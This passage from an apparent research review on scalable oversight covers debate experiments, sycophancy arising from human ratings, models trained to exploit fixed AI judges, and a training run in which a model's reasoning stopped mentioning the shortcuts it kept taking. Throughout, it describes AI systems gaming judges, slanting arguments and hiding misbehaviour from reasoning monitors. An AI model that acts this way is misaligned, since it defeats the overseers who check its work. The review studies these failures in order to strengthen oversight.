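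Training a model on these ratings would probably push it away from the accuracy-first behaviour, but the averages give little reason to expect ever more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also found the more sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable. Some users liked the GPT-4o update, which seems to be evidence to the contrary, but that update changed more than the model's level of flattery. People may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner rather than its accuracy. If so, a more tactful model could be both accurate and popular, and approval and correctness would conflict less than these ratings suggest.

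### Correcting the ratings, or chasing the next fault

On the victim-side reading, the ratings are at fault, so developers should correct them. Shapira and colleagues suspect that ratings favour agreement most when the person who wrote the question also rates the replies, which developers could easily test by using separate raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where users need correction. Developers could also give raters more time and better information or, as Lang and Forré propose, infer what raters believed when they gave their ratings.

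The evidence supports this reading. Training on correctness produced far fewer misleading answers in the 2024 study, and supplying the missing passages helped turn a failing setup into one that raised accuracy by 23 points. Some models have sycophancy rates near zero, so developers can almost eliminate the kinds of sycophancy that current tests measure.

An attacker-side researcher would reply that those tests measure only known faults, and that once developers correct these, training will reinforce others. Shapira and colleagues' own remedy illustrates the problem. They would subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief, and they prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing such agreement while changing the model's behaviour as little as possible. But the penalty requires a detector for agreement, and they warn that training against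 an imperfect detector risks exploiting its errors. For instance, a reply could avoid saying that the user is right but mention only facts that support the user.

The 2024 programming result also fits this reading, since the trained model made fewer of the mistakes evaluators checked for and evaluators accepted more of its wrong programs. But Wen and colleagues trained against one fixed reward, without correcting it and training again. Their experiment shows faults shifting toward what evaluators don't check, but not that the faults would keep shifting after each correction.

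The two readings predict different numbers of false approvals. Suppose people wrongly approve 100 of a model's answers, 60 because the answers flatter them and 40 because they can't spot invented evidence. The developer corrects the ratings so that flattery is no longer rewarded, then retrains the original model. If the fault lay in those ratings alone, about 40 false approvals should remain. If training instead leads the model to exploit the other weakness, the number approved because of invented evidence should rise, perhaps to 70 or 80. The correction would still be worth making, but it would achieve much less than the developer expected.

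A useful experiment would retrain the same starting model with and without the correction, at several strengths of training, on questions whose answers the researchers know. New evaluators with limited time would then judge the outputs, and the researchers would count all false approvals, including kinds they hadn't anticipated. A rise in the uncorrected kinds as training gets stronger would favour the attacker-side reading, while a lasting fall in the total would favour the victim-side one. The answers should be hard for the evaluators to check, but the model should be able to work them out, which wasn't possible for most of the question-answering examples in 2024.

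That experiment could settle whether training moves the errors, but not whether the model intends anything. To learn more about intent, researchers could reward the same model for finding the faults in its own approved answers. If it can't find them, it probably didn't plant them deliberately. If it can, it may have known about them when it wrote the answers, or it may have noticed them only once it had a reason to look.

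## Debate experiments with human judges

Debate relies on a second copy of a model to find the faults in an answer and point them out to the overseer. Several groups have tested this idea on people since 2022. In most of these experiments, the debaters argued competently but had no practice at fooling judges. Victim-side and attacker-side researchers can therefore accept the same results and still disagree about whether judges who cope with ordinary arguments would cope with a skilled, misleading debater.

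### How experimenters assign sides and measure accuracy

A typical experiment starts with a question that has two possible answers, and the researchers know which is right. They assign a debater to each answer, so one debater has to argue for the wrong one. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge picks an answer. Accuracy is the share of picks that are right, and random guessing would average 50%.

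Speaking order can distort the result of a debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found a significant advantage for the second speaker when debaters took turns before an AI judge. The second speaker can attack an argument the first has just made, and nobody answers the second speaker's final speech. Many experiments therefore have both debaters write each round at the same time and show the arguments in both orders.

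Judges' accuracy also needs a baseline, because they may already know some answers. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that researchers typically assign, and that is wrong half the time. This baseline is weak because a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%, as does a judge who believes none. Outside the laboratory, an AI normally argues for the answer it favours. If that answer is right 80% of the time, a judge who always believes the AI scores 80%. A debate format that brings judges to 65% would therefore do better than consultancy with assigned answers, but worse than consultancy in which the AI chooses its answer.

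Assigned consultancy is still informative about a deceptive AI. As Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) explain in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a judge who sees no contrary evidence can't easily tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. But comparing debate with assigned consultancy exaggerates how much debate would add to advice from a mostly honest model.

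*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about experiments with AI judges, uses a fairer baseline called open consultancy, in which the AI chooses its own answer. Debate still helped in five of eight debater-judge pairings, mainly by getting judges to reject wrong answers. According to the post, a one-sided consultant also makes judges agree more often, an effect that overall accuracy can hide. The related paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), found that false approvals made up at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of the 20 conditions reviewed.

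### Debates about a text the judge can't read

The first results, reported by Parrish and colleagues in 2022, showed that short debates, with one or two turns per side, did not help people answer hard questions about long passages.

Later experiments gave the debaters a larger advantage over the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let debaters read a story that the judge could not see. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, and they did worse when the consultants were stronger. Khan and colleagues also found that debate helped when AI debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. They found that human judges outperformed AI judges in every format they tried.

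Khan and colleagues' experiment bears on the attacker-side worry because they optimised their debaters to be persuasive, and judges became more accurate. However, they optimised the debaters on both sides, and debaters could quote the story in a form that the judge knew was genuine. A dishonest debater therefore had fewer ways to win, because it couldn't invent evidence. In a dispute about whether a safety experiment supports a conclusion, a judge might have no quotation that settles the matter.

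Michael and colleagues classified the causes of wrong verdicts, and some verdicts had more than one cause. In consultancy, 52% of mistakes involved a judge who never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In debate, 46% involved an honest debater who could have used the story better, 25% a judge who stopped after one round, and 29% a dishonest debater who appealed to a judge's mistaken intuition. Better honest debaters should miss less of the useful evidence, and a rule could stop judges from finishing early. But dishonest debaters would improve too, which could make their appeals to mistaken intuitions more effective.

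A debater who finds a flaw in the opponent's argument also needs a judge who can make use of it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, read 24 debates that their strongest AI judge had decided wrongly. The judge had made a logical error in 11 of the 12 debates about formal reasoning. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw.

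The benefit of debate may also depend on the judge having less information than the debaters. Elasky and Nakasako report that debate's advantage disappears when the judge can see everything the debaters see. A reviewer who can read the whole code change to the order page is in that position. An opponent might still help by pointing out which line to look at, but the hidden-text experiments don't test this.

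### Judges who already hold a belief

Overseers often already have an opinion on the question they are judging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) studied people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change. According to later work comparing the two sets of results, debate made these judges more accurate, but AI judges with assigned personas did better than the people. Many participants had probably heard the arguments on these topics before.

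In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wanted subjects on which people would have only weak opinions, so they chose ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, images of black holes and mirror-image biological molecules. They wrote ten narrower questions about each. Their experiments included 507 people after excluding participants who failed an attention check or rushed.

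Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that aircraft can or cannot reliably fly faster than sound. Carro and colleagues used this answer to balance the number of participants who began with a true belief against the number who began with a false one. Participants then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the aircraft example, they chose whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and concluded they weren't viable.

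In the debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each defended one of the specific statements in three turns of up to 100 words, without knowing what the participant believed. In the consultancy condition, a single copy defended one statement and the participant could question it. Afterwards, all participants chose again.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
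| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The gain from debate was statistically significant. Of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer, 35% changed it, compared with 11% of the 38 who began with the right one. This rules out the possibility that debate merely confused people into guessing, which would also have raised the group's score because it started below 50%. In consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%. A lone advocate therefore changed more minds than a debate did, but people were about as likely to give up a right answer as a wrong one, and they ended up more confident.

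This is good evidence that an opposing voice can correct an overseer's errors, but the final accuracy is less impressive. Of the 92 people, 53 ended up right, and coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in eleven. Accuracy among people who began with the false general belief rose from 20% to 44%, still below half. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, got about 85% of the specific questions right without any debate. Participants would probably have scored far higher by copying an ordinary chatbot's answers, although, as with Recchia and colleagues' freelancers, copying would have provided no oversight.

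Carro and colleagues also tested whether the correction carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as after a debate on the question itself. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the result wasn't significantly better than chance.

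### AI models in the judge's seat

Researchers often use weaker AI models in place of human judges. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that this substitution is unreliable. The same kind of debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

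These models already knew many of the answers, which left little room to improve. Carro and colleagues therefore instructed models to hold a true or false general belief, so that about half their initial answers would be wrong. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% but barely changed Claude Sonnet 4's overall score. Carro and colleagues told each judge to answer authentically from its assigned perspective, but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Some judges that failed to update may therefore have been following the first instruction.

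Debate may help most when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge, which would explain the mixed results. A judge close to their level would gain little, and a much weaker one couldn't evaluate the arguments. The human judges would be an exception, since they presumably knew far less than Claude Opus 4.5 and still benefited. Carro and colleagues call this explanation tentative because they didn't vary the capability gap directly.

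### Assigned falsehoods and chosen ones

Carro and colleagues describe their results as average-case. The debaters had not been trained to win, and they defended statements that researchers had written and assigned. The false statements were plausible, but the debaters could not choose ones that people tend to believe.

Letting a dishonest debater choose which falsehood to defend can matter a great deal. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes measuring a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. A test that assigns falsehoods at random will seldom include the one that judges fall for, but a dishonest debater who knows which one works can choose it every time.

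Carro and colleagues' earlier work suggests that models might make such choices. In the 2025 experiments, they described to each model a judge who disagreed with it, then asked which side of a subjective question it would like to defend. The models tended to choose the side the judge would favour. The questions had no correct answers and the actual judge was an AI told to be objective, so the experiments show that models prefer positions they expect the judge to agree with, but not that they can deceive people.

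Those experiments also found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This supports debate's premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But a model assigned a falsehood may argue for it less persuasively than it could, and judges who resist it might not resist a model that had learned to lie well. Debaters trained to win would provide a better test. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, reports such training, but with another AI as the judge.

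### Slanted arguments about detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment that tested human judges with arguments written to mislead. Each of 369 people judged one debate about a detective story they had not read. One AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges could earn a small bonus for accusing the right person.

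Liu and colleagues used one plain debate for each of four stories. In the other 64 debates, one side presented its case in a way meant to exploit a known bias, such as the tendency to find longer arguments more convincing. That side accused the real culprit in half of these debates and the innocent suspect in the other half. Both sides had to stick to the facts of the story.

Slanting an argument moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 14 points. The estimates for the four kinds of slant ranged from 7 to 11 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. Slanting worked for both true and false accusations, so training a debater on such verdicts would reward slanting whichever side it argued.

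The first speaker won 71% of debates when neither speaker slanted its case, 67% when the first speaker did, and 50% when the second did. Slanting therefore seems to have helped the second speaker but not the first. However, only 72 people judged the debates without slanting, so the 71% may be too high by chance.

Judges were also right more often when the culprit's accuser spoke first (63% against 41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but the same side opened in every version of a given story, so the two stories in which the accuser spoke first may have been easier.

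Judges were poor at noticing the slant. About 55% reported biased argument in slanted debates, but so did 49% in plain ones. Only 30% correctly named the slanted side. Those who did were less likely to vote for it (48% versus 63%), but they were no more accurate about the culprit, because the slanted side was often telling the truth. Self-reported experience of judging debates gave no reliable protection.

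This is only partly a worst-case test, because the debaters followed instructions and had not learned from human verdicts. Liu and colleagues kept a slanted debate only if it shifted the verdict of at least one of six AI models towards the slanted side and shifted none away, but this was light selection pressure and it came from AI judges. A debater that practised against people might be considerably more persuasive. However, only one side slanted its case in each debate. If both sides learned to do it, the effects might partly cancel, or an honest side might learn to point out the slanting.

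Judges in the plain debates were right only about 51% of the time, so this experiment can't show a reliable judge becoming unreliable. A better test would start with a format in which judges usually reach the right answer, as in the hidden-text experiments, and then introduce an opponent who has practised misleading them.

### The argument for diverse juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, give a theoretical reason to expect the worst case to differ. They consider recursive debates, which, like prover-estimator debate, reduce a complex problem to small questions for the judge. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, they argue that systematic errors in the judge could let dishonest debaters win, as Irving had also warned, and that a diverse jury may reduce the risk.

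A jury helps if its members have different blind spots. Suppose three judges are each always wrong on their own 10% of the small questions, and these blind spots overlap only by chance. A majority will then be wrong on 2.8% of the questions. With seven such judges, a majority will be wrong on about 0.3%. These are the jury's error rates against ordinary arguments, but a dishonest debater that can find the questions a majority gets wrong and steer the debate to them still wins every time. The protection a diverse jury offers therefore depends on how hard those questions are to find.

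Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. For the human votes, they grouped existing participants into 72 panels of three who had read the same debate. Majority voting raised the panels' accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest accuracy of any human format. Weighted voting got only two more panels right than majority voting, so its advantage is uncertain.

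In the three experiments that supplied these judges, individuals were right about 59% of the time after the debate. If three such judges erred independently, their majority would be right about 63% of the time, close to the 62.5% that Carro and colleagues observed. This is encouraging for juries, but 72 panels are too few to rule out that judges often make the same mistakes.

The average also hides a large difference between panels. After a majority vote, panels were right 83.3% of the time when most members had started with the true general belief and 41.7% when most had started with the false one. Given Condorcet's jury theorem, a company that chose all its jurors from one background might therefore do worse by adding more.

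Discussion didn't measurably improve the accuracy of the human votes. In small groups that talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who discussed the question with two AI models, each defending one of the statements, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

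### AI panels and the pull of the majority

Discussion can make a panel of judges less accurate, as happened with panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. A judge in the minority after the debate changed its answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a judge in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, these rates were 53.8% and 5.1%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

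In panels of seven judges, all the same model, minority judges with the true general belief gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted the correct answer 8.6% of the time. This suggests that the minority was not simply yielding to better arguments. Carro and colleagues suggest that the wrong views may have been more persuasive, or that judges instructed to hold a false belief may have held to it more firmly.

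The pattern reversed when panels were drawn from five different models. Minority judges with the true belief gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted the correct answer 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. This fits the argument of Voudouris, Witte and Akata, but the judges in the mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from the mixture of models alone.

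Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven gave no reliable improvement. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models as judges, gives a formula that helps explain why. Let K be the number of judges, ε the error rate of each, and r the correlation between their errors. The variance of the panel's error, a measure of how far chance can move the share of wrong votes, is

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)r] / K

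If the judges' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), three judges cut the variance to a third of a single judge's, and seven cut it to a seventh. If r is 0.8, three judges cut it by only 13% and seven by 17%, so the four extra judges add little. In *SLMJury*, the best three-judge panel was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

None of these juries faced a debater that could choose its claim or steer the dispute. Carro and colleagues also didn't test voting by mixed AI panels, which would be closer to the original proposal than discussion is.

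Confidence weighting, which gives more influence to more confident judges, can work against ordinary arguments but might fail against misleading ones. In Carro and colleagues' debate and human discussion experiments, judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, so it made sense to give them more influence. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, and each extra point of confidence on a seven-point scale was associated with 19% higher odds of choosing the slanted side. That association was barely significant, and the two experiments used different tasks. But if a skilled opponent can make judges confident in the wrong answer, weighting would give the most influence to the judges who had been misled.

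## What happens when a model is trained against a fixed judge

Most of the debaters that faced human judges had never practised on them, and training against a judge provides that practice. The damage to oversight depends on how fast a debater finds the judge's errors during training, and on whether an opponent in the game can prevent it.

Researchers usually study training against a fixed judge with an AI model as the judge, because even a small experiment needs thousands of verdicts. One modest training run from October 2026 used 9,600 answers, which would take a person 1,600 hours to judge at ten minutes each. Researchers also choose tasks with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics. They hide the correct answers from the judge but use them to see when the judge's approval and correctness diverge.

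Researchers can also freeze an AI judge so that it doesn't tire, learn or grow more trusting. Its chance of missing each kind of fault, m(k) in the earlier formula, then stays the same. If it starts approving a larger share of the wrong answers, the answers must have changed. A frozen judge therefore provides a cleaner test of the attacker-side claim about selection than a human judge does.

### Learning mathematics from a weaker judge

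In the fullest test, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve about two thirds of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon surpassed the judge, as a company's next model might surpass the older one judging it.

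In the simplest setup, a solver wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate setup, a critic wrote a short argument against the solution before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes approved the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model learned both roles. In a third setup, an automatic answer checker replaced the judge, to show roughly how well the model could do with accurate rewards.

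When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained the same kind of manipulation. When it trained with a critic, its accuracy rose more slowly and then held steady.

To track the judge, Brown-Cohen and Kenton used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Let TP be the number of right answers the judge approves, FN the right answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it approves and TN the wrong answers it rejects. Then:

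MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Suppose a model gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and the judge approves 63 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 72% and the MCC is 0.61. Later in training, the model still gives 70 right answers, but the judge now approves 69 of them and 27 of the 30 wrong ones. Approval has risen to 96%, while the MCC has dropped to 0.20. In the real experiment, the MCC declined steadily when the solver trained alone and stayed stable for much longer when it trained with a critic.

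When there was no critic, the judge's written verdicts also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checking became more superficial. The judge was frozen, so the cause must lie in the solutions it was reading, though the same change in a person would look like fatigue or habituation. Yu and colleagues found that human reviewers of AI-written code comment less over time, and part of the cause might likewise be a change in what they are reading.

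### What "45% of the gap" means

The headline result is that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap. This compares the peak accuracy of the three setups on problems the model had not trained on:

(debate − solver alone) / (answer checker − solver alone) = (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

Debate therefore raised peak accuracy by about two percentage points. Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. This seems right, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and may keep training while the model gets worse.

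The comparison pools four debate runs with slightly different settings and compares them with three runs of the solver alone and one with the answer checker. Brown-Cohen and Kenton calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

They also repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. Learning to satisfy the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. They attribute this to the judge making similar errors on all kinds of question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few exploitable questions in a large training set could teach a model a habit that works on the rest.

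In another experiment, the solver was instructed to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. This shows that rewards can matter more than instructions, but it is little evidence about a model with a hidden aim of its own, because a prompt is a mild form of misalignment.

### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic's reward also depends on the judge, so it has the same incentive to exploit the judge's errors. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of critiques, the critic won almost every debate, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

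Each critique was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words. The limit stabilised training, but it could also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. It didn't make critics honest. Some were instructed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training they rarely did.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate a critic that sometimes misleads the judge, because they discard the critic after training and keep only the solver. A critic that gets correct solutions rejected does less damage than a solver that gets incorrect ones approved. If the judge approves 40% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones, the solver still earns four times as much reward, on average, for a correct solution. But if the critic wins 99% of debates whether or not the solution is correct, the reward contains almost no information about which solutions are correct.

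This may explain a result from Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver became more accurate even while the critic learned to exploit the judge with baseless objections. They note that the starting model could already solve most of the problems, and think Wells and colleagues limited the length of its reasoning for this reason. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the model learning to work within that limit.

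A weaker judge benefited more from extra debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and keeping its verdicts under fifty words. A solver trained alone exploited this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the exploitation, and letting the solver answer the critic slowed it further. With both additions, the solver was nearly as accurate as with the normal judge and a critic. But the critic relied mostly on bluffing, and the solver's replies became more aggressive, so the extra round helped without producing the careful exchange that debate is supposed to encourage.

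It is unclear whether the critic has to learn alongside the solver. In preliminary tests, Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that using a frozen critic worked no better than using none. Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by selecting the best of several attempts, found that adding a critic helped but that optimising it added little. If frozen critics are good enough, developers could avoid much of the risk that the critic learns to exploit the judge.

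### Judges who check and judges who defer

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky and colleagues, tested when a critic helps, using 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. Unlike in the hidden-text experiments, the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. The critic could agree with the solution or object to it.

In three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, adding the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, compared with letting the solver argue alone. The judge rejected about as many right solutions as before. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

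In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept doing its own checking. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. One judge did its own checking in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. This resembles automation bias in people. Someone reviewing the order page can verify the comment "this line removes the ownership check" by looking at the line, but they aren't checking the code if they only count how many AIs approve.

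Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which adds mathematics problems, describes the requirement more simply as a minimum level of judge ability. Elasky and colleagues also didn't train any models. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later replies added nothing. During training, critics might learn to make objections that persuade the judge without helping it check.

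### Judge ability and the pace of exploitation

Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. This suggests that the problem depends on the gap in ability between the judge and the model. Alternatively, the pace of judge hacking might depend on the judge's own ability, whatever model it is judging. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations by training two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems with various frozen judges.

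Wang measured exploitation by how far the judge had moved from its starting error rate towards approving everything:

fooled fraction = (share of wrong answers approved now − share approved at the start) / (1 − share approved at the start)

The table shows six of the twelve pairings. The judge's ability is the chance, before training, that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The last column gives the estimated number of training steps it took for the fooled fraction to reach one half.

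| Model in training | Judge | Judge's ability | Wrong answers approved at the start | Wrong answers approved in steps 101–150 | Steps to reach one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 19 |
| 0.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 26 |
| 0.5B | OLMo 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 25 |
| 0.5B | Llama 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 44 |
| 0.5B | Qwen 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 192 |
| 1.5B | Qwen 7B | 0.87 | 22% | 54% | 90 |

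One comparison, which Wang specified in advance, counts against the importance of the size gap between judge and model. The 3B judge was 6.3 times as large as the 0.5B model trained against it, while the 7B judge was only 4.9 times as large as the 1.5B model trained against it. If a larger gap protected a judge, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to fool, but training fooled it about three and a half times as fast. A second comparison also counted against the gap's importance.

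Across all twelve pairings, better judges ended up less badly fooled. The evidence about how quickly they were fooled was weaker, and Wang could not formally separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the capability gap between judge and model. The judges gave single-word verdicts without reasoning, and only one was smaller than the model it judged. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the case that matters most for scalable oversight, in which the judge is much less capable than the model.

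The table directly supports the selection argument. Even the best judge went from approving 16% of wrong answers at the start to approving 47% later. Three other judges began at 27 or 28% and ended between 76 and 89%, so a judge's initial error rate was a poor predictor of its later one. Most of the answers that fooled the judges were ordinary wrong solutions, with no sign that the models needed to understand the judge.

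Training on the judge's rewards also didn't make these small models noticeably better at mathematics. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, but the smaller model's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The judge's rewards therefore seem to be why the larger model, at least, didn't improve.

### Attempts to repair the judge

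The natural victim-side response is to improve the judge, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case in which this was harder than it looked. An automated process for improving AI agents raised a score from 23.1% to 80.0% by exploiting a weakness in the judge, with no real improvement in the work. The revision history had given no sign of that weakness. The developers then spent six rounds rewriting a different judge's instructions and comparing its verdicts with expert labels for 54 code repositories, but they failed to fix that judge.

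Changing the procedure worked much better in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026). When the judge had to commit to its own answer before seeing the model's, false approvals fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. The judge needs to be able to answer the question, so this method would help much less with work that a reviewer couldn't do alone. A reviewer could use it on a school mathematics problem, or on a permission check by writing down what the check should do before reading the agent's code.

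### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers who read it for signs of misbehaviour are another kind of judge. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Yet signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

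If those signs track the real number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

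The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any released model. It doesn't show that the model decided to hide anything, since training could have reinforced solutions whose reasoning didn't trigger the penalty. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That protects the reasoning as evidence, but it means developers must find other ways to discourage the shortcuts they find there.

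### Replacing the frozen judge with people

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model optimised strongly against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws in it unless something in the training prevents this. They expect AI models to do most of the judging in future, while people design the rules of debate and audit the results. Human error would then matter mainly in those two tasks and in choosing the judge.

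Training against a frozen judge resembles ordinary RLHF, which also uses a stand-in for human raters that stays fixed between updates. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing to people. But people who judge a model directly would differ from a frozen judge in ways that could help or hurt.

A person who has caught a trick once may recognise it the next time, whereas a fixed judge can keep missing it indefinitely. But people can also grow tired or too trusting, which could raise their miss rate even if the model's answers stayed the same.

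A model that learns one person's weaknesses also might not fool someone else. Wang tested a version of this by showing a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge rarely fooled the Llama judge, but those that had fooled the stronger ones sometimes did. Changing reviewers might therefore protect a company mainly against crude exploits, and the most troublesome faults would be those that fool good reviewers in general.

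Existing human experiments don't show how these effects combine. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people more reliably than it helped weaker AI judges, but they didn't train the debaters against either kind of judge. None of the training experiments described here used people's live verdicts as the reward.

Such an experiment looks feasible. Wang's 3B judge was half fooled after about 26 steps of 64 answers each, or roughly 1,700 answers. At three minutes per answer, people would need about 83 hours to judge that many. Their yes-or-no verdicts would give the model less information than the graded scores Wang used, so training might require many more answers. But even ten times as many would take about 830 hours, around half the time freelancers spent on research in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment.

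The researchers could train copies of the same model against live human judges and against a fixed model of those judges built from their earlier verdicts, each with and without a critic. They would also need to tell changes in the judges from changes in the answers. They could do this by keeping a fixed collection of older answers, some right and some wrong, and mixing different but equally difficult ones into what people judge each day. If people miss more errors in the new answers but no more in the old ones, training has probably led the model to exploit their weaknesses. If they miss more in both, they are probably getting tired or too trusting.

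Finally, new judges should assess the trained models. If the answers fool them as often as they fooled the original judges, the model has learned to exploit mistakes in judgement that people share, and replacing the reviewers would do little good. If the new judges catch most of the errors in the answers, the original judges may have grown tired or the model may have adapted to them in particular, and rotating reviewers would be an easy defence.

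## Whether the two models call for different safeguards

Rotating reviewers costs little, but most other safeguards take time or money, so it matters whether the two models lead to the same choices. Victim-side researchers ask whether a safeguard reduces errors on ordinary cases, while attacker-side researchers ask whether it would still reduce errors if developers trained the AI with the safeguard in place. Nearly all the experiments with people test ordinary cases, so claims about whether a safeguard would still work after such training rest mostly on reasoning about how it works.

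### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

To counter automation bias, victim-side researchers recommend that reviewers form an opinion before seeing the AI's verdict, which gives them something to compare it with. This is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", designs that interrupt quick, intuitive acceptance. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), these designs originated in fields such as medicine and aviation, as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

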